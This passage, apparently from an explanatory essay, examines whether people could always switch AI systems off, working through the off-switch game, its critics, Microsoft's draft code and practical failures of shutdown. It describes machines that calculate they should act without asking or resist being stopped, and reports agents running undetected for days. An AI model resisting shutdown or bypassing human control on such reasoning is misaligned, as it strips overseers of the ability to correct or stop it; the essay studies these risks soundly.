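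On some problems, even a large increase in computing power brings only a small gain. LeCun's example is finding the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. With *n* cities there are (*n* − 1)!/2 possible routes. If a computer has just enough time to check every route through 20 cities, one a million times faster could do the same for only 24. Pinker similarly writes that understanding does not follow Moore's law, the rapid growth in computing power, because people gain knowledge by testing explanations against reality.

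However, clever methods can solve problems that speed alone cannot. In 2006 researchers found the shortest route through 85,900 points, using methods that rule out most routes without examining them. Pinker's point about testing is also weaker in some fields than in others. A drug trial takes years no matter how clever its designer is, but a mathematician needs no experiment and a programmer can run a test in seconds.

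In a contest, moreover, returns may diminish only after one side has practically won. A chess player whose Elo rating is *d* points above an opponent's can expect an average score of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points raises the expected score from 50% to 91%. Another 400 points raise it only to 99%, because the stronger player was already close to the maximum.

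How far this applies outside chess depends on the contest. No amount of intelligence would let a player win at noughts and crosses against someone who knows the game, and a general with a brilliant plan still needs troops. Diminishing returns are therefore a good reason to doubt that a superintelligent machine could do anything it liked, though it might still beat people at something important.

### What ability implies about danger

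Machines that turn out to be more capable than forecast are not necessarily about to run amok, because a disaster needs more than ability. If a machine proved the Riemann hypothesis, for example, that would not be evidence that it seeks power. In the earlier illustration, each of Winfield's five steps had a one in four chance. If the first step, building an AI equal to a human being, becomes certain, the chance of disaster rises from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 256, but disaster still depends on the other four steps.

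The failed forecasts weaken one reassurance, that there is plenty of time. In 2015 LeCun agreed with Elon Musk that important issues would arise once human-level AI was near, according to a commenter's summary in the forum discussion of Ng's remarks. LeCun still thinks it isn't near, and he expects the work to be harder than people think. But in April 2026 he said that within five years researchers might "at the very best" be convinced they were on a good path to it, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). Even this cautious forecast rules out human-level machines only until about 2031, whereas Ng was talking about centuries.

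A machine's limitations can also make it dangerous. In the same lecture LeCun called today's systems "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" and complained that almost none of the agents companies are building can predict the results of their own actions, which he said "might be dangerous". He is right. An agent that can act but can't foresee the consequences may be more dangerous than either a weaker agent or one with better foresight, so sceptics can't treat every limitation as a safeguard.

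The argument also depends on which abilities machines lack. The slow progress of household robots is good evidence against an uprising of mechanical servants, and it suggests that machines will need people for physical work for some time. It is almost irrelevant to cyberattacks, which require no physical work. Newport predicts more such attacks but no superintelligence. This is more plausible than Ng's prediction of centuries of safety or Wang's of imminent superintelligence, but it depends on machines continuing to need people to maintain their power supplies and build their chips.

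## The argument that people could always switch a machine off

As long as machines depend on people for power and chips, people can cut off the supply. Many sceptics think this settles the matter, whatever a machine's goals or intelligence. In Popular Science, Pinker points out that when HAL turns on the crew in *2001*, the surviving astronaut disables it with a screwdriver. He writes that without human cooperation, a power-hungry AI would be an "impotent brain in a vat". He grants that one can imagine a malevolent, tamper-proof computer that is always on, but advises against building one.

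Pinker also quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who imagines an AI that instantly designs a faster chip for itself. To make the chip, it would need a factory with airlocks and filters, a great deal of energy, and materials from all over the world, and getting these takes time. Scientific American quotes Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, as asking, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" He expected them to turn the computers off.

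LeCun made two similar points in his last two replies to Russell in the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. One was that physics limits even the most intelligent machine, whose size and needs leave it open to physical attack. He noted that a virus can kill a person despite being far less intelligent. The other was that a second machine, built only to neutralise the rogue one, "will win every time" if it has similar computing resources, because specialised machines always beat general ones.

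HAL is an awkward example for Pinker because it killed four of the five astronauts before the survivor disabled it with a screwdriver. Russell's coffee robot is also a problem for the argument, since it would have a reason to stop people from using the switch at all.

### The off-switch game

In a 1951 radio talk, the mathematician Alan Turing considered keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a machine would have a reason to allow this. Russell was one of the authors. In their model, a robot wants to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It has one action in mind and three choices:

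- It can act without asking, which in the model covers any way of bypassing the person's control.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait, and the person then either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting without asking is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20, or 4. If the person always judges rightly, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting for her decision is worth 0.8 × 10, or 8. The robot therefore does best by leaving the switch alone. It needs no separate rule about obedience, because being switched off prevents an action that would have worked against its own goal.

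Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the person always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is better whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action would turn out good or bad.

Real people make mistakes. Suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 20 × *e* = 8 − 12*e*

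Waiting is worth more than 4 only if *e* is below one third. If she is wrong more often than that, the robot does better by acting alone. If she decides by tossing a coin, waiting is worth only 2, and the robot learns nothing from her decision.

The robot's confidence matters as much as the person's judgement. In the table, the values stay at +10 and −20, but the robot's estimate of how likely the action is to be good changes.

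| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting alone | Value of waiting if she is always right | Error rate above which the robot acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is certain of its goal gains nothing by waiting, because it can't learn anything from her answer. Waiting is worth 10 × (1 − *e*), which equals the value of acting alone if she never errs and is lower if she ever does. Russell's coffee robot is in this position because its designers gave it a fixed goal and made it certain of that goal.

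Sometimes a machine should not defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. They also expect adults to make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, so the error rate in their model falls as the stakes rise instead of staying fixed at *e*. With one setting of that model, the person wrongly stops the good action 27% of the time but wrongly allows the bad action, where more is at stake, only 12% of the time. Waiting is then worth about 5.4, which is still better than acting alone.

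Designers can't simply make a robot doubt everything, though. The paper shows that a robot is less useful when it has more doubt than the evidence justifies, and that this loss grows as it has more actions to choose from. A company that sells agents therefore has a commercial reason to make them confident.

### Where the result breaks down

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, by the philosopher Neth (2025), is the main published criticism. In his example, a robot called Rob must decide whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob estimates that the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, which means a 90% chance that she would like the hotel. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking her first is worth 40.5 if her answer is reliable. Because asking adds only 0.5, Rob does better to book without asking once the chance of a misleading answer exceeds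 about 1.2%. An error rate that high is plausible, because people mishear questions, lie and deceive themselves.

One can reply that a machine with good reason to be confident should sometimes overrule a confused owner, as the toddler's car does. Neth accepts this if the machine's starting beliefs about what people want are reasonable. But the off-switch game was meant to protect people whose machine has the wrong goal. If that protection depends on giving the machine the right starting beliefs, designers face a problem that is probably as hard as giving it the right goal.

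Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, had already shown that a programming error could make a machine ignore an order to stop. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the theory behind the off-switch game.) In his example, there is a 10% chance that the machine's model of human values has a plus sign where there should be a minus. The error matters half the time, and when it does, the person loses 50. Her average loss is therefore 2.5, more than the 2 she could gain at best. The faulty machine carries on because it calculates that doing so is very valuable.

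Carey found that a built-in rule to obey every stop command solves the problem in the simplest case, but not if the machine can avoid the situations in which the command works. He concluded that the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button".

Even a flawless machine and a perfectly rational person can fail to agree if they know different things. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant that has some code for deleting files. The code suits either the old or the new version of the person's operating system. Only she knows which version she has, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

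| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| She has the old version | +3 | −5 |
| She has the new version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, her best policy is to say yes only if she has the new version, and the average value is 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is 1.75. So an assistant whose interests exactly match hers sometimes acts without asking her. It could safely leave every decision to her if it could tell her everything it had seen. But if she gets only some more information, in some cases the assistant should then defer to her less often.

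Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limit, which is that the robot in their game can learn what the person wants only from her decision. If it could find out another way, it might have a reason to disable its off switch, learn what she wants, and then decide for itself whether to act. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists this restriction among the conditions the result needs, along with a machine with well-calibrated doubts and a person whose decisions are a good guide to what she wants.

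The critics have shown that a machine that is unsure of its goal may still resist shutdown, but they haven't shown that a machine that is certain of its goal would be safer. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), which presents a later version of the model, found that when the person is imperfect, the robot leaves its off switch working only if it has some uncertainty. This finding is useful to designers but hard to apply today because, as Neth notes, nothing in the design of current language models obviously corresponds to the calculations in these games.

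### Microsoft's draft code

Developers of language models mostly try to directly train models to be willing to stop. *The Veto Variable* describes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's argument that training that rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown could make deference a stable trait.

Microsoft proposed rules for such training in September 2026, in a draft code of conduct for its own models. The draft bars the models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, according to *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026). The code also ranks human control above finishing a task, and a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026).

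That ranking makes sense given the shutdown tests, in which models almost always complied once their instructions said that shutdown took priority over everything else. But the code so far only describes what Microsoft wants. According to Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, the company has not yet used it in training and plans to publish a revised version towards the end of the year to guide development from 2027. Anthropic's experience with its constitution suggests that some of these principles will carry over to new situations and some won't. The code also covers only models that Microsoft develops itself, and its customers use other companies' models too.

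Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) lists "loss of control" among the dangers for which the company checks its most advanced models. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model that is in use.

### What a working switch requires

A machine that never resists can still be hard to stop. Hadfield-Menell, in *The Off Switch*, a set of slides, separates the "extraordinary" problem of a machine that resists from "ordinary" engineering problems, such as telling whether a shutdown is necessary and bearing its cost. In practice, a switch works only if four things happen:

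1. Somebody notices that the machine is doing harm.
2. Somebody with the authority to stop it decides to do so.
3. The order reaches every copy that is running.
4. People accept the cost of doing without the machine.

If each of these happened 90% of the time, independently of the others, the switch would work about 66% of the time.

Schmidt's confidence that people would notice was reasonable for harm done in public. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began posting antisemitic messages on the social network X. Users noticed at once, and xAI stopped Grok's text replies the same day. Hidden harm takes longer to find. OpenAI detected the July 2026 attack only after its agents had been at large for 11 days, and one of Claude's break-ins went unnoticed for seven months.

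The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a more extreme reason for doubt in 2008, quoted in Scientific American. A mind a million times faster than a human one would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, so people would lose before they had decided to act. Such a machine would still have to wait for the outside world, as Naam points out. But the delays of 2026 happened without anything like that speed, because nobody was looking in the right place.

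A machine's owner may not want to switch it off, even when everyone can see the problem. Around the start of 2026, people were using Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children without their consent. xAI first responded by limiting image-making on X to paying users, and it tightened the rules further only after an international outcry. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok without waiting for the tighter rules. This was misuse rather than a machine running amok, but it shows that a company can have a working switch and be slow to use it.

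**Reaching every copy.** xAI could stop Grok quickly because it ran the service itself. Nobody can stop a model this way once its weights are public. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model for anyone to download. Italy ordered a block on DeepSeek's app within days over privacy concerns, and South Korea suspended new downloads of the app in February. Neither measure affected the copies of R1 that people were already running on their own computers. LeCun's point that a machine's size makes it vulnerable holds for a data centre, but a single well-equipped server can run R1.

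To switch off an AI system by cutting the power to its data centre, people might have to accept the loss of every other service that runs there. On October 20, 2025, a fault in Amazon's data centres in Virginia gave an idea of the possible disruption, affecting banks, messaging apps and many other services around the world for much of a day. Stopping a machine can also be dangerous in itself. When San Francisco's traffic lights failed that December, stationary Waymo cars blocked junctions.

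Emotional attachment can also make a machine hard to switch off. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. Many users had grown attached to the old model and protested. OpenAI brought it back for paying customers within days, even though the model itself had done nothing to prevent its retirement.

In the 2019 debate, Russell had argued that people could not switch off Facebook's algorithm, because it operated inside a corporation built to maximise profit. That is an exaggeration, since regulators can order a company to stop. But an owner who earns billions of dollars from a machine has a strong reason to keep it running, even if the machine does nothing to protect itself.

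Sceptics can fairly point out that people eventually stopped the machines in most of these cases. Anthropic cut off live web access for its tests, and Waymo took its cars off the freeways. These steps were less disruptive than shutting down a system that hospitals or power companies rely on, and the harm had been small enough to allow for some delay.

### A machine to stop the machine

LeCun's proposed defending machine would act when people are too slow or too weak to do so. Zador similarly suggested "protector robots" whose only purpose would be to stop other robots from killing people. Russell called the idea "frankly terrifying" and joked that America's gun lobby would approve. Bengio took him to mean that such robots would carry weapons and could have badly chosen goals of their own.

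LeCun answered that the defenders would be more like police than soldiers, with authority over AI systems but not over people. This would make them safer if they kept to that limit. But the defenders are machines too, and they are supposed to solve the problem that machines may not keep to the limits people set.

Specialised machines don't always beat general ones, either. A chess program on a laptop easily beats a general language model at chess, which supports LeCun's argument, but general language models now compete with the best programs built only for translation. Chess also has fixed rules, whereas a defender can't know in advance where a rogue machine will do harm. A defender that stops 99% of harmful attempts has a 63% chance of letting through at least one in 100, if the attempts are independent.

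LeCun's condition about computing resources is more promising. AI companies and governments control far more computing power than a rogue program is likely to obtain, so the defenders could greatly outnumber it and limit the damage, even if they could not prevent every attack. This advantage depends on the companies' own systems not going rogue, and most of the known incidents began inside those companies.

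LeCun also thought that if a machine became clever enough to stop people from setting its goals, an equally powerful machine could set them instead. He compared this to a standard technique in which one neural network learns to evaluate another's output. Bengio, who helped invent that technique, replied that such evaluators tend to be biased and that much more research was needed.

### Power, chips and repair

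Naam's argument about chip factories has held up well. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC announced a factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began large-scale production there only in late 2024, even with plenty of money and human help. No machine could do this alone, and Brooks's survey of household robots suggests that none will be able to soon.

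But Naam was arguing against a machine that improves itself by making better chips, and a machine can also improve through better software. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, the same chips could do eight times as much after two years. Factories therefore limit how fast AI can improve, but they don't stop it from improving.

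Existing computers need constant attention as well. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Most came from faulty hardware, and problems with the chips themselves caused about 59% of all interruptions. Software dealt with nearly all of them, and only three needed significant work by staff, but software can't replace a broken part. Even if every chip problem had destroyed a chip, the cluster would have lost only about 10% of its chips a year at that rate.

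The chips could probably keep working for years without people, but the electricity supply could not. Power stations need fuel, storms bring down lines, and cooling systems leak. A machine that killed everyone today would soon lose its power. That is a strong reason not to kill everyone if the machine plans ahead and has the goal of staying on. It is less reassuring if the machine can't foresee the results of its actions, which is LeCun's complaint about present agents, or if it will finish its task before the power fails.

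A machine can also need people without being under their control. Pinker's brain in a vat is impotent only "without the cooperation of humans", and people cooperate with AI systems every day because companies pay them to. The technicians who replace broken parts in a data centre usually don't know what its programs are doing. OpenAI's agents depended on people for all their electricity in July 2026, and people kept supplying it throughout the attack because they didn't know there was a reason to stop.
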